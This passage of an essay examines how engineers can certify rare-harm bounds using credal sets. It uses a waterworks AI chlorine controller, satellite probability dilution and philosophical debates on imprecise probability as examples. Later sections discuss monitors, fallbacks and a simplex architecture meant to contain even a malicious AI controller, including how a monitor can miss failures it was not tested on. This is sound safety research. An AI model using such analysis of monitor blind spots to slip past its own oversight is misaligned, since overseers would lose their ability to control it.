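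Löhr and colleagues avoid some of this by counting how many training examples resemble the photograph in the network's internal representation, and widening the set when there are few. In a test with a network trained on pictures of blood cells, their method scored 0.983 at recognising breast scans as unfamiliar. The ensemble that takes the range of its members' predictions scored 0.025, which means it was nearly always more uncertain about blood cells than about breast scans. An engineer who relied on that ensemble to widen the bounds in unfamiliar conditions would usually have got narrower ones.

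### Fifty-one votes and one overdose

Experiments on photographs can test whether a method's sets contain a distribution that the method wasn't given, and measure how wide those sets are. They provide little evidence about probabilities near one in ten thousand. With 51 votes per photograph, the smallest share above zero is about 0.02, two hundred times the waterworks limit. A unanimous vote doesn't establish a probability of zero either. If each voter had a 5.7 percent chance of choosing another label, all 51 would still agree about one time in twenty. Pooling the votes from all the photographs would give a precise average, but coverage depends on the distribution for each photograph.

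The votes also measure something different from harm. Hofman, Damke and colleagues call them a reasonable proxy for the label distribution because they consider the people who label the photographs part of the process that the network has to predict. That makes sense for a blurred photograph of an animal. But whether chlorine exceeds a limit doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so the votes of 51 engineers wouldn't measure how often overdoses happen.

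In *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, Wang and Chau (2026) turn votes into credal sets for training. The most popular label's share of the vote becomes its minimum probability, and the rest of the probability can be distributed among the labels in any way, which gives a contamination set. If the vote is unanimous, the set contains only the distribution that gives every other label a probability of zero. Their theorem assumes that these sets contain the true distribution, and they note that the construction does not guarantee this.

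Both measures can also mislead about harm. Efficiency averages the interval widths over all labels. Suppose harm is one of ten labels, its probability can be anything from 0 to 0.5, and one other label gets the rest. Only two of the ten intervals have any width, so the efficiency is 0.9, even though the upper bound on harm is 0.5. Coverage treats errors in both directions alike, so an interval that lies entirely above the true probability of harm counts as a miss, even though its upper end is still a valid upper bound.

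When harm is rare, the number of similar cases limits how low the upper probability can go, whichever network is used. In the method of Löhr and colleagues, if a label never occurs among $e$ similar training examples, its upper probability is $1 - t^{1/e}$, where $t$ is the likelihood threshold. With $t$ at 0.05, the engineers would need about 30,000 similar days without an overdose, or 82 years, to bring this down to one in ten thousand. The researchers' implementation uses at most the 200 nearest examples, so at this threshold the upper probability can never fall below about 0.015. At the threshold of 0.95 that they used in most experiments, the lowest possible value is about 0.00026, which is still above one in ten thousand. A threshold of 0.95 is also not cautious, since in a standard problem with one unknown parameter and plenty of data, the interval it gives contains the true value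 only about a quarter of the time.

When there are too few votes to estimate the true distributions, a researcher can construct them instead. For tables of data without repeated labels, Hofman and colleagues trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and treated its predictions as the true distributions. They then drew new labels from those distributions, trained a different model on them and checked its credal sets. They kept the trees shallow so that the distributions would not put nearly all their probability on one label. A test for rare harm would need distributions that do, for example from a simulated plant whose probability of an overdose is exactly one in a million on most days and 0.02 on a few. The result would be exact for the simulator, but the engineers would still have to argue that their plant resembles it.

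## Is a bound near one an honest answer or a failure of the method?

For rare harms, even a good method with plenty of data can leave the upper probability far above the acceptable limit. Engineers could avoid this by replacing the credal set with a single prior and reporting one probability, which would usually be much lower. Satellite operators already work this way, and their experience shows that a reported probability can be low because of ignorance.

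### Satellites that look safer when the tracking is worse

When two objects in orbit are about to pass close to each other, an event called a *conjunction*, analysts estimate both positions from tracking data and calculate the probability of a collision. *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019) reports that operators typically move the satellite if this probability is at least one in ten thousand, the same as the waterworks limit.

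In this calculation, worse tracking data can make a collision look less likely, an effect called *probability dilution*. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2019) traces it to a more general problem with using a single probability distribution.

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, reduce the satellite problem to a plane. The satellites collide if the distance between them is less than $R$, their combined radius. The analyst measures their separation in two directions, each with a normally distributed error of standard deviation $\sigma$, and uses a flat prior, which favours no position over any other. The resulting probability distribution for the true separation is normal and centred on the measured one. The probability of a collision is the share of this distribution inside a disc of radius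 $R$ centred on zero separation. As $\sigma$ grows, the distribution spreads out and less of it lies inside the disc.

This share is largest when the measured separation is exactly zero. Even then it is only

$$P(\text{collision}) = 1 - e^{-R^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

If $\sigma$ is ten times $R$, the probability of a collision cannot exceed 0.005. If it is 200 times $R$, the maximum is 0.0000125, so the analyst will be at least 99.998 percent sure of a safe pass whatever the measurement. Once $\sigma$ is more than about 71 times $R$, no measurement can bring the probability up to one in ten thousand, so an operator who waits for that probability before moving the satellite would never move it, even if it was about to be hit.

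Cunen and colleagues simulated satellites that were only just on a collision course, with $R$ at 2 and a true distance of 1.99. They drew 100,000 data sets at each level of noise. As the noise increased, the average Bayesian probability of a safe pass rose, although the satellites were going to collide every time.

Balch and colleagues prove that something similar can happen to any method that turns data into an ordinary probability distribution with a density. Let $\theta_0$ be the true value of the unknown quantity, $Y$ the data and $Q_Y$ the distribution that the method produces. For any $\alpha$ and $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a set $A$ that does not contain $\theta_0$ and for which

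$$P_{\theta_0}\{Q_Y(A) \ge 1-\alpha\} \ge p.$$

This result is called the *false confidence theorem*. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 and $p$ at 0.95, it means that some false claim gets at least 99 percent confidence in at least 95 percent of data sets.

The idea of the proof is to draw a small ball around the true value. As the ball shrinks, so does the probability that the method gives it, and a small enough ball nearly always gets less than one percent. Because the probabilities of a claim and its opposite must add up to one, the method then gives more than 99 percent to the false claim that the true value lies outside the ball.

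### An upper probability from the same measurement

Upper probabilities don't have to add up to one. A collision and a safe pass can both have an upper probability near one, which is how a credal set represents not knowing how likely each outcome is.

In Martin's inferential model, the upper probability of a claim is the highest p-value among the hypotheses that satisfy it. A true separation at distance $d$ from the measured one has a p-value of $e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. If the measured distance between the satellites is $m$, and $m$ is greater than $R$, the nearest colliding position is $m-R$ away. Therefore

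$$\overline{P}(\text{collision}) = e^{-(m-R)^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

Cunen and colleagues propose a third number, taken from a *confidence distribution*. It looks like a Bayesian posterior but is calibrated so that, if the true distance is exactly $R$, the confidence in a collision is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The table compares the three numbers for a measured distance of 5 and an $R$ of 2.

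| Standard deviation of the tracking error | Bayesian probability of a collision, flat prior | Confidence in a collision | Upper probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.003 | 0.98 | 0.993 |
| 250 | 0.00003 | 0.9998 | 0.9999 |

When the tracking is worst, the Bayesian analyst leaves the satellite where it is. The upper probability of a collision is almost one, because the data can't rule it out.

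For satellites, Balch and colleagues recommend drawing a region around each object that contains its true position with a chosen confidence, and moving the satellite if the regions overlap. In the simplified problem, a 99 percent region around the measured separation reaches the collision disc exactly when the upper probability is at least 0.01. This rule would miss at most one percent of satellites that are really on a collision course. This error rate doesn't give the probability of a collision on a particular pass.

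Imprecision alone would not achieve this. If the analysts allowed every prior and updated each by Bayes' rule, the upper probability would be one even with excellent tracking. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) likewise credits calibration with preventing dilution. It also points out that the degree of belief in a collision, a lower probability, can become diluted, so an operator who looked only at that number would have the original problem again.

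### Is the low probability wrong?

Some Bayesians see no mistake in the satellite calculation. Commenters on the online essay *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* argued that space is vast and satellites are small, so someone who knows nothing about two satellites should think a collision unlikely. One can likewise be confident of losing a lottery without knowing the winning numbers. Another commenter compared the theorem's proof to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would have bet that the bullet would land outside the circle.

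The bullet hole comparison fairly describes the proof, since only someone who knew the true value could choose the ball. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, acknowledges that the original theorem shows only that affected claims exist. He then gives a partial description of them as, roughly, claims that a quantity lies outside some convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The claim "these satellites will not collide" has this form because the collision disc is convex, and the analysts choose that claim before they see any data. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) also rejects the charge that only trivial claims suffer, and demonstrates the effect in an ordinary linear regression with 1,000 simulated data sets of 25 observations each. Safety claims often have the affected form, because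 engineers want to show that a plant's true parameters lie outside a small dangerous region.

The lottery comparison is harder to answer. If separations between passing satellites really are spread out as the flat prior assumes, then three in a thousand passes with a calculated collision probability of 0.003 will end in a collision, so the number is right. The simulation by Cunen and colleagues does not contradict this, since it includes only satellites that are about to collide. Even *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023), which uses the theorem to criticise Bayesian posteriors, grants that there is no false confidence if the prior probabilities are real and part of the model.

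Nobody drew the waterworks at random from a known population of plants, so a flat prior over its sensor errors would usually be a convention. Andrew Gelman, himself a Bayesian, complained before the theorem appeared that probabilities derived from noninformative priors tend to be too strong (*The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities*, 2015). He considers them valid given the prior, but thinks they typically make no sense without that condition. Cunen and colleagues trace the satellite problem to a vague prior combined with a quantity, here the distance, that is not a linear function of the measured positions. A Bayesian can accept all of this and reply that the analyst needs a better prior, which is a good reply if records can justify one. Otherwise, much of the reassurance comes from the choice of prior.

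Hejduk and colleagues, who work on NASA's conjunction programme, have a practical objection to caution. They agree that a low but diluted probability does not show that a satellite is safe. They still recommend treating it like any other low probability when deciding whether to move, because the alternatives cost too much. They examined about 11,000 conjunctions of twelve NASA spacecraft from 2017 and 2018 and counted how many would have called for a manoeuvre one day before the closest approach:

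| Rule | Conjunctions that call for a manoeuvre |
|---|---|
| Calculated probability above one in ten thousand | 33 |
| Highest probability over all smaller tracking errors above one in ten thousand | 75 |
| 95 percent region overlaps the collision disc | 335 |

The middle rule is also an upper probability, over a much narrower credal set. It keeps the measured distance fixed, shrinks the tracking error and uses the highest collision probability that results. It would slightly more than double the number of manoeuvres, whereas the region rule would multiply it by ten. Manoeuvres interrupt scientific work and have their own dangers, such as a stuck thruster.

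Hejduk and colleagues also argue that about 95 percent of the debris large enough to destroy a satellite is too small to track, so operators already accept most of the risk. This argument is weaker, because the danger from untracked debris doesn't make avoiding a tracked piece less worthwhile. But the tenfold increase is a serious drawback, and it makes their policy reasonable for choosing between two risky options. A certificate, however, is supposed to show that a risk is low, and Hejduk and colleagues agree that a diluted probability can't establish whether it is.

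### An urn that might be all green

Philosophers have objected to very wide credal sets as descriptions of what a person should believe. *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard 2013) opposes the view that someone with no evidence about a claim should let its probability range from 0 to 1. Rinard attributes versions of this view to James Joyce, Peter Walley and others. In her example, someone is about to draw a marble from each of two urns.

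1. She is certain that the first urn contains only green marbles, and she has no information about the colours in the second.
2. She should definitely be more confident of drawing green from the first urn than from the second.
3. On the usual reading of a credal set, this means that every distribution in her set gives green a higher probability for the first urn.
4. So no distribution in her set can give green from the second urn a probability of one, and the set does not cover the whole interval.

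A defender might exclude only the two endpoints, 0 and 1. Rinard then introduces an urn with a million marbles, all green except one. The person should also be more confident of drawing green from this urn than from the unknown one, so every distribution must give drawing green from the unknown urn a probability below 0.999999. Rinard adds that very wide sets can make learning impossible, a problem Joyce also noted.

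Even if the argument succeeds, it would only lower the upper probability of an overdose from one to just under 0.999999, far above the 0.0001 needed to certify the plant. To reach 0.0001 by the same method, the engineers would have to be definitely less confident of an overdose than of drawing the only red marble from an urn of ten thousand, and someone who knows nothing about the plant has no grounds for that.

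The argument also concerns degrees of belief, while the waterworks set contains possible descriptions of the plant. Rinard herself makes this distinction. A person can drop the opinion that green is certain without ruling out that the urn is in fact all green. The engineers' bound is supposed to cover every chance of harm that the evidence leaves open, so their set has to include the plant that always overdoses, which corresponds to the all-green urn.

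According to Rinard, Joyce also denies that a person's set must include every chance that might be the true one. Suppose a fair coin has selected one of two urns, one all blue and one all red. The chance of drawing blue is now either zero or one, but Joyce holds that the person's probability for blue should be exactly one half. Likewise, if a fair coin had decided whether the waterworks received strong or normal chlorine, engineers who reported a bound of one would be ignoring what they knew about the coin. But Joyce's argument doesn't help when they know nothing about the supplier.

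If a narrower interval replaces the full one, any exact endpoint looks arbitrary. Rinard suggests giving up the idea that an interval completely describes a state of belief. On her reading, an interval from 0.00001 to 0.99999 excludes the numbers outside it and leaves open which numbers inside are acceptable. In *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness*, she argues that every account of belief faces this trade-off between accuracy and specificity. A harm bound fits her reading quite well, because it excludes the probabilities above it and makes no claim about the ones below.

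### Two bets and two drums

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, goes further and rejects imprecise probabilities of any width. He imagines offering someone two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses 10 dollars if it rains and wins 15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins 15 dollars if it rains and loses 10 if it doesn't.

She knows in advance that both bets are coming, cares only about money and will not change her mind about the weather in between. If she takes both, she gains 5 dollars for certain. Suppose her probability of rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A's expected value then ranges from a loss of 5 dollars to a gain of 12.50, and Bet B's from a loss of 7.50 to a gain of 10. If she judges each bet by its lowest expected value, she refuses both and gives up the certain 5 dollars.

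Elga's argument runs as follows:

1. A perfectly rational person would not refuse both bets, because taking both is certain to leave her better off.
2. An acceptable rule for choosing with imprecise probabilities must therefore forbid refusing both. Many well-known rules permit it, including those of Isaac Levi and Walley.
3. Some rules forbid it by picking an exact number, such as the midpoint of 0.45. But if the evidence is too vague to support an exact probability, it is also too vague to support the exact betting prices that follow from the midpoint.
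4. The remaining rules require her to take Bet B because she has refused Bet A. But the money at stake in Bet B and her beliefs about the rain are the same as if nobody had ever offered her Bet A. If she may refuse Bet B on its own, she may refuse it now.
5. No acceptable rule is left, so a perfectly rational person has exact probabilities.

Levi rejected the first step. He held that a person need not use the same distribution for both decisions. Teddy Seidenfeld, discussing someone who would take neither side of a similar bet, wrote that he was sure "cowards may be rational". Other defenders of imprecise probabilities dispute the fourth step. They argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that a person can reasonably choose a plan for both bets at once. Elga considers plans and argues that a person who loses nothing by breaking one has no reason to keep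 it.

A guardrail could make the same mistake as the bettor. Suppose the waterworks has two drums of chlorine, one much too strong and the other much too weak, and nobody knows which is which. Drawing from either drum alone could cause an overdose, so a guardrail that assessed the drums separately would block both. Drawing equally from both would certainly give the normal strength. Calculating the bound for the whole plan avoids the mistake. Elga's objection to plans has less force here, because engineers can build a controller that carries out the plan they verified.

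Even if Elga is right, safety certificates would still need credal sets. He allows that the same evidence may permit several probability functions, as long as each is exact. Ten perfectly rational engineers could therefore give ten different probabilities of an overdose. A regulator who wanted a bound all of them could accept would still have to report the highest.

### When every option fails

The practical objection, which does not depend on any theory of rationality, is that if all the bounds are one, a guardrail that blocks actions whose bounds exceed a limit will block everything. Suppose harm includes illness from untreated water as well as overdoses, and the engineers use the vacuous credal set. They must run the controller, dose by hand, halve the dose or shut the plant down. The guardrail blocks all four because each has an upper probability of harm of one, even the shutdown, which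 could make people ill by leaving the town without clean water.

In the experiment with exploding machines, the episode ended when no machine passed the check. A real system needs a default for such cases, and the default can be dangerous. NASA's default is to leave the satellite in its orbit.

When options have equal bounds, comparing them under each distribution sometimes still ranks them. Suppose that only overdoses count. A full dose causes an overdose if the chlorine is strong or very strong, and half a dose does so only if it is very strong. If nobody knows anything about the chlorine's strength, the upper probability of an overdose is one for both options. But under every distribution, the half dose is no more likely to cause an overdose than the full dose, so the engineers can rank the two without narrowing the set of distributions.

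The comparison does not settle which option is safer when the options have different weaknesses. If the controller might have a hidden fault and the operators might be careless, some distributions favour the controller and others favour the operators. If untreated water also counts as harm, the half dose is no longer clearly better either, because it might leave bacteria alive. So a regulator who refuses the controller a certificate has not shown that hand dosing is safer.

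Similar reasoning leads to a much more general paralysis. One argument in ethics is that nobody has an impartial altruistic justification for preferring any action over another, because people are unaware of so much that might matter. The argument relies on imprecise probabilities, and the 2026 post *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, which summarises Elga's paper of the same title, gives this as a reason not to worry about it. Accepting exact probabilities removes the paralysis, but it also means acting on differences between numbers that the evidence may not support.

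A bound near one can therefore be an honest answer to whether the evidence rules out a high risk, without helping engineers decide what to do. To decide, they have to add something, such as a default, a comparison between options or a judgement about which models to take seriously.

### Strokes and floods

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning with credal sets by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, adds prior weights over many hypotheses, each of which is a credal set. The agent assumes the worst distribution within each hypothesis but weights the hypotheses as an ordinary Bayesian would.

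In an online discussion of the theory, a critic was suspicious of choosing policies by their worst case. In the worst case, he wrote, he would have a stroke in the next few seconds and die, and he did not choose policies by how well they handled that. He added that if the truth might lie outside all the hypotheses the agent considers, the agent doesn't know the real worst case either.

The reply was that one of the hypotheses can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke in the next few seconds, and that the agent can learn this hypothesis and plan accordingly. On this account, the agent assumes the worst only about what is unknowable, not about everything still unknown.

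The reply also criticised the alternative, *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised form of Bayesian learning that considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simple ones. No computer can carry it out, so a simple universe could not contain an agent that used it. A version that could run on a real computer would have to assume that the whole universe is simple and easy to compute, which is false. Infra-Bayesianism assumes only that the universe has some simple, easily computed properties that an agent can use. That partly answers the critic's second point, because a hypothesis can be right about one property of the world and leave everything else open.

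The reply works for strokes because doctors' records of past strokes support a limit on how often they happen. We can use the waterworks to test whether it also works for a harm that nobody has observed.

Suppose two hypotheses both give an overdose a probability of one in a million on dry days. The first gives the same probability during floods, and the second allows any probability during floods. The engineers give them prior weights of 0.99 and 0.01. By the contamination formula, with the second hypothesis's weight as $\epsilon$, the upper probability of an overdose on the first day of a flood is about 0.01. Ten dry years without an overdose would not lower it, because both hypotheses give that record the same probability. To meet the limit during a flood, the engineers would have to give the second hypothesis a prior weight of at most about 0.000099.

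The reply therefore covers an unseen harm only if something learnable connects it to what people have seen. A limit on how much chlorine the pump can deliver would make that connection, provided the pump works the same way in a flood. Without a connection, the harm is one of the unknowable things about which the theory assumes the worst. Then only the prior weight keeps the bound below one, and that weight has to come from somewhere other than the plant's records.

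### Wider sets for higher stakes

Another approach keeps several credal sets and chooses among them by how important the decision is. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a rule of this kind in 1982. As Elga describes it, each distribution in the set has a number for its *epistemic reliability*, meaning how well the person's knowledge supports it. The person drops the distributions that are not reliable enough, finds each option's lowest expected value over the rest, and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

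The philosopher Brian Hill developed the idea into a theory of confidence. In his version, a person has a series of credal sets, each inside the next. The small sets reflect everything she is inclined to believe, including judgements she holds with little confidence, while the larger sets reflect only those she holds with more. When little is at stake, she can act on a small set. As the stakes rise, she needs more confidence in the judgements behind her choice, so she uses a larger set.

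The waterworks models form such a series, from the nominal model alone to the set of every distribution. For a trial run with the outlet to the town closed, the engineers might use only the nominal and meter models, under which the plant just passes. Before supplying the town, they might also require the sensor model, and the plant would fail.

This explains how a sensible person can ignore the possibility of a stroke when choosing lunch but take it seriously when writing a will. It also prevents the vacuous set from blocking every small decision. But using the smaller sets is not strictly honest, because they omit models that the evidence has not ruled out.

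The approach leaves three judgements to the engineers who use it. They have to rank the models, and a record can help them do this only when the models predict it differently. They also have to measure the stakes, which is difficult when they don't know how bad an overdose might be. Finally, they have to decide how wide the set must be for each level of stakes.

Making the ranking more exact does not settle that last question. Rinard considers sets in which each distribution has a precise degree of membership, and objects that nobody could justify the point at which the degree first rises above zero. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) proposes a higher-order model to avoid two problems that ordinary credal sets can have, dilation and failure to learn. People at the waterworks would still have to decide how much doubt to accept before a town drinks the water.

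The approach also gives the least help when the stakes are highest. If the worst outcome is a few days of bad-tasting water, the engineers can use a narrow set and get an informative bound, but if it is thousands of deaths, the rule calls for their widest set. If that set is vacuous, the bound is one again. To avoid this, someone has to decide which models are too far-fetched to include even when thousands of lives depend on the answer.

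## Which certificates can be both honest and useful?

Even when the upper probability of harm is one, engineers can tell a regulator more without dropping any model from the set. Besides the overall bound, a certificate can include the risk under a named assumption, with or without a monitor to check that the assumption holds. It can also include how much risk an action adds, or how much uncertainty there could be about the plant before its risk exceeded the limit.

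### The assumption and the chance that it fails

The nominal model's one in a million depends on assumptions, such as that every drum contains chlorine of the strength printed on its label. Call this assumption A. The strongest claim that the engineers can defend is that A fails on at most one day in a hundred. A *conditional certificate* gives both figures. By the law of total probability,

$$P(H) = P(A)\,P(H \mid A) + P(\text{not }A)\,P(H \mid \text{not }A) \;\le\; \overline{P}(H \mid A) + \overline{P}(\text{not }A),$$

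because no probability exceeds one. The total here is 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001, a hundred times the limit and almost exactly what one percent of contamination gave.

The total alone doesn't show what needs fixing. Another plant with the same total, 0.010001, might overdose on one day in a hundred under an assumption that fails on one day in a million. That plant would need a better controller, whereas the waterworks needs better checks on its drums. A reader who knows more about A than the engineers do can also use the separate figures to recalculate the total. If the supplier's tests show that A fails on at most one day in 100,000, the reader can replace 0.01 with 0.00001. The total is then 0.000011, and the waterworks passes without a new proof.

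Giving only the one-in-a-million conditional bound would be worse, because a developer can make that bound as low as she likes by assuming more. In the extreme case, A is the assumption that no overdose occurs. The bound given A is then trivially zero, and the entire risk is the probability that A fails.

When there are several assumptions, the engineers can add up the highest probability of failure for each, whether or not the failures are related. Ten assumptions that each fail on at most one day in 100,000 together contribute at most 0.0001. Adding the nominal probability of one in a million puts the total just over the plant's limit.

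Every certificate depends on its argument containing no mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a scientific risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster assuming that its main argument is correct, and applies this point to assessments of particle physics experiments. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) concludes that the upper bound on the Large Hadron Collider's total risk consists mostly of the chance that the safety assessment is flawed, whether because of a miscalculation, faulty data or a doubtful assumption.

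A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make harm certain. This answers people who objected that the reasoning of Ord and his co-authors might prohibit everything, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can disprove the risk. People have dropped a great many pencils, so we have good reason to think the risk is tiny even if a particular proof of that is wrong. The sum above uses the worst case for days when A fails, but engineers may use a lower figure if they can defend it.

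Ord and his co-authors say their argument would make a large difference even if there were a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and one should take safety reports at face value. At the waterworks, giving 90 percent weight to the one-in-a-million figure and 10 percent to the total of 0.010001 yields about 0.001, still ten times the limit. Ord and his co-authors also think that methods of avoiding flawed arguments, such as testing an argument's predictions, could often make errors several orders of magnitude less likely.

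### Watching the assumption

The engineers can also try to notice when A fails. They install a monitor that measures the chlorine in the treated water and hands control to a simple fallback when the reading departs from the model. Let $u$ be the bound on harm while A holds and $v$ the highest probability that A fails. Let $m$ be the highest probability that the monitor misses a failure, and $f$ the highest probability of harm once the fallback has taken over. Leaving false alarms aside for the moment,

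$$\overline{P}(H) \le u + v\,[\,m + (1-m)f\,].$$

If the monitor misses at most one percent of failures and the fallback is perfectly safe, the bound is $0.000001 + 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000101$. This is about one in ten thousand, roughly a hundred times lower than without the monitor, but still slightly above the limit. The plant passes only if the bracket is at most 0.0099. Misses and unsafe fallbacks both count toward that figure, so if the monitor misses half a percent of failures, the fallback can cause harm at most about 0.49 percent of the time.

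False alarms matter because they switch the plant to its fallback on ordinary days. A monitor that always raised the alarm would never miss anything, but the plant would run on its fallback permanently. If false alarms occur on 5 percent of days and the fallback has a 0.49 percent risk, they add about 0.00025 to the bound, which is more than twice the limit.

A monitor's great advantage is that engineers can test it on staged failures. They can close the outlet to the town, connect a drum of strong chlorine and see whether the alarm sounds. About 300 staged failures without a miss would give 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below one percent, which would take a month at ten tests a day. Showing directly, with the same confidence, that overdoses occur on fewer than one day in ten thousand would take 82 years without an overdose. However, 95 percent confidence describes the error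 rate of the test, so a strict upper probability would also need a stated belief about the monitor.

Staged failures cover only the kinds that somebody has thought of. If one real failure in ten is of a kind the monitor can't detect, the miss rate is at least ten percent and the bound is at least 0.001. Untested situations are therefore still a problem, though a smaller one. Without a monitor, they had to make up less than about 0.01 percent of all days, whereas with one they have to make up less than about one percent of the days on which A fails.

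The miss rate also has to be the rate on days when A has failed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components fail independently, each with probability at most $1/n$, both fail with probability at most $1/n^2$. Without independence, the guarantee is only $1/n$. For example, very strong chlorine might damage the monitor's probe so that it reads low. The monitor would then miss every such failure, and the bound would return to 0.01 however well the monitor performed on other days.

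The fallback needs its own certificate. A timer that releases a fixed dose would be a bad fallback at this plant, because it would overdose the water when the chlorine was too strong. Closing the valve does not depend on A, but the town would eventually receive untreated water. If a reservoir holds twelve hours' supply, closing the valve is safe provided that somebody repairs the plant within that time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that disabling a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving is unsafe, so they want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. They also suggest letting the main system run only for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or hand over to the backup.

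A proof can also cover the timing of the handover. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes the *black-box simplex architecture*, in which an advanced controller runs only while a simpler one could still recover the system. The verifier only has to check that the system will still be recoverable about two steps ahead, rather than show that the advanced controller is safe in the long run.

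At the waterworks, suppose harm means more than 5 milligrams of chlorine per litre, and each ten-minute step raises the concentration by at most 0.5. Closing the valve takes one step, so a state is recoverable if the concentration is at most 4.5. The AI controller may therefore take another step only while the concentration is at most 4. This works even if the controller is malicious. But the maximum rise of 0.5 has to hold for the strongest chlorine a supplier could deliver. Otherwise the rescue again depends on an assumption that it should work without.

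Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of this research programme, wrote in reply to Ammann that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This is true of an unconditional guarantee, but a conditional one leaves a known gap, and the monitor acts on that gap. At the waterworks, the gap makes up nearly all of the bound.

### The harm that acting adds

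Sometimes the largest doubt has little to do with the system under review. Let harm now include any illness from tap water, and suppose nobody knows whether a factory upstream pollutes the river. The upper probability of harm is one with the AI controller and one without it. A *relative bound* limits only the difference that the controller makes:

$$\sup_{P \in C}\,\bigl[\,P(H \mid \text{act}) - P(H \mid \text{do nothing})\,\bigr].$$

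Suppose the river makes people ill with probability $b$, which can be anything from 0 to 1 depending on the model. If, in every model, the controller causes illness on at most one in a thousand of the days when the river does not, the difference is at most $0.001(1-b)$. The relative bound is therefore 0.001, even though the background risk is completely unknown.

The verifier has to subtract the risk without the controller from the risk with it inside each model, and only then take the supremum. Subtracting one upper probability from the other gives $1 - 1 = 0$, which is too low because the controller may add 0.001. Subtracting the lowest risk without the controller from the highest risk with it gives $1 - 0 = 1$, which is correct but vacuous, because it compares acting on a polluted river with doing nothing on a clean one.

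In the May 2026 thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the UK research funder, Ammann gives this kind of bound as an example of a safety specification. The bound limits the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". The thesis doesn't show when such a bound is informative.

One way to get the models to agree is to limit how often the action can matter. If the company uses the AI controller on one randomly drawn day in a thousand and doses by hand otherwise, the controller can add at most 0.001 to the risk on any given day compared with always dosing by hand, whatever it does and whatever is in the river. To limit the added risk to one in ten thousand by this method alone, the company would have to use the controller about once every 27 years. A physical limit on what the controller can change would be more practical.

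The relative bound is also vacuous if some model in the set makes the action harmful and inaction harmless. For example, the factory might release a substance that is safe on its own but poisonous when combined with a higher dose of chlorine. Under a model in which the river always contains this substance, raising the dose is certain to cause harm and leaving it alone causes none, so the difference in the probability of harm is one. Unknown background risk therefore cancels only if it doesn't interact with the action. As in the comparison with hand dosing, we usually can't establish the lack of interaction from records of past days.

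Engineers also have to define "doing nothing", which could mean leaving the dose at its present level or adding no chlorine at all. If the verifier takes the present level as the baseline and updates it after every change, a hundred small increases that each add at most 0.001 can together add 0.1. Fixing the baseline at the start avoids this, but after a year engineers may no longer know what the plant would have been like without the controller.

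Even a relative bound of zero allows a plant to make people ill every other day, so it cannot replace an absolute limit. It can also miss harm that the controller causes. Suppose people fall ill on ten percent of days with or without the controller. The difference is zero whether the controller has no effect or prevents all of the old illnesses and causes as many new ones on other days. A specification that counts every harm the controller causes would need to bound the probability that people fall ill on a given day and would have stayed well without the controller. In this example, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1.

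### The largest doubt the plant can bear

In all three of these certificates, somebody has to supply a probability that an assumption fails or a limit on what an action can do. A *tolerance report* leaves the final judgement of doubt to the reader. It states the largest contamination weight at which the plant still meets its limit. If the nominal risk is $p$ and the limit is $L$, that weight is

$$\epsilon^* = \frac{L - p}{1 - p} = \frac{0.0001 - 0.000001}{1 - 0.000001} \approx 0.000099.$$

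A reader whose doubt about the nominal model is below about one in 10,100 can accept the plant, and anyone with more doubt should refuse it. The engineers have not claimed that the doubt is this small, so their report is honest even if they don't know how large the doubt is.

Its weakness is that the answer is nearly the same for every good plant, because the tolerance can never exceed the limit of 0.0001. Few people can tell whether their doubt about a model is one in 5,000 or one in 20,000. Someone who judged by how often published science contains errors would have far more doubt than the limit allows. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* cites a finding that one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had flawed statistical results. Many of those flaws may not have affected the conclusions, but one in ten is a thousand times the limit.

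The report becomes more useful if it lists what might be true instead of the nominal model. The formula is the same, with the alternative's risk in place of the one in the denominator:

| If the nominal model is wrong | Daily risk of an overdose | Largest weight at which the plant passes |
|---|---|---|
| The flow meter drifts | 0.0001 | any weight |
| The chlorine sensor reads low | 0.02 | about 1 in 200 |
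| The supplier delivers strong chlorine | 0.9 | about 1 in 9,100 |
| Anything at all | 1 | about 1 in 10,100 |

An inspector can ignore the flow meter. She can look at the cleaning records, so she may well have an opinion on whether the chance of a dirty sensor is below one in 200. The last row still requires a judgement about the unknown, but she can see how much of the case depends on it.

Tolerances also show how much a safeguard helps. Adding a safe fallback and a monitor that misses one percent of failures raises the largest weight in the last row from 0.000099 to about 0.0099, or one in 101. Many more readers could honestly say their doubt was below that. As with nested credal sets, a town with more at stake can demand a larger tolerance before it accepts the plant.

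The unit used for the radius matters too. The waterworks tolerates a Kullback–Leibler radius of about 0.00036 nats. That figure is correct, but an inspector cannot compare it with what she knows about drums and sensors.

### Can the proof reach the water?

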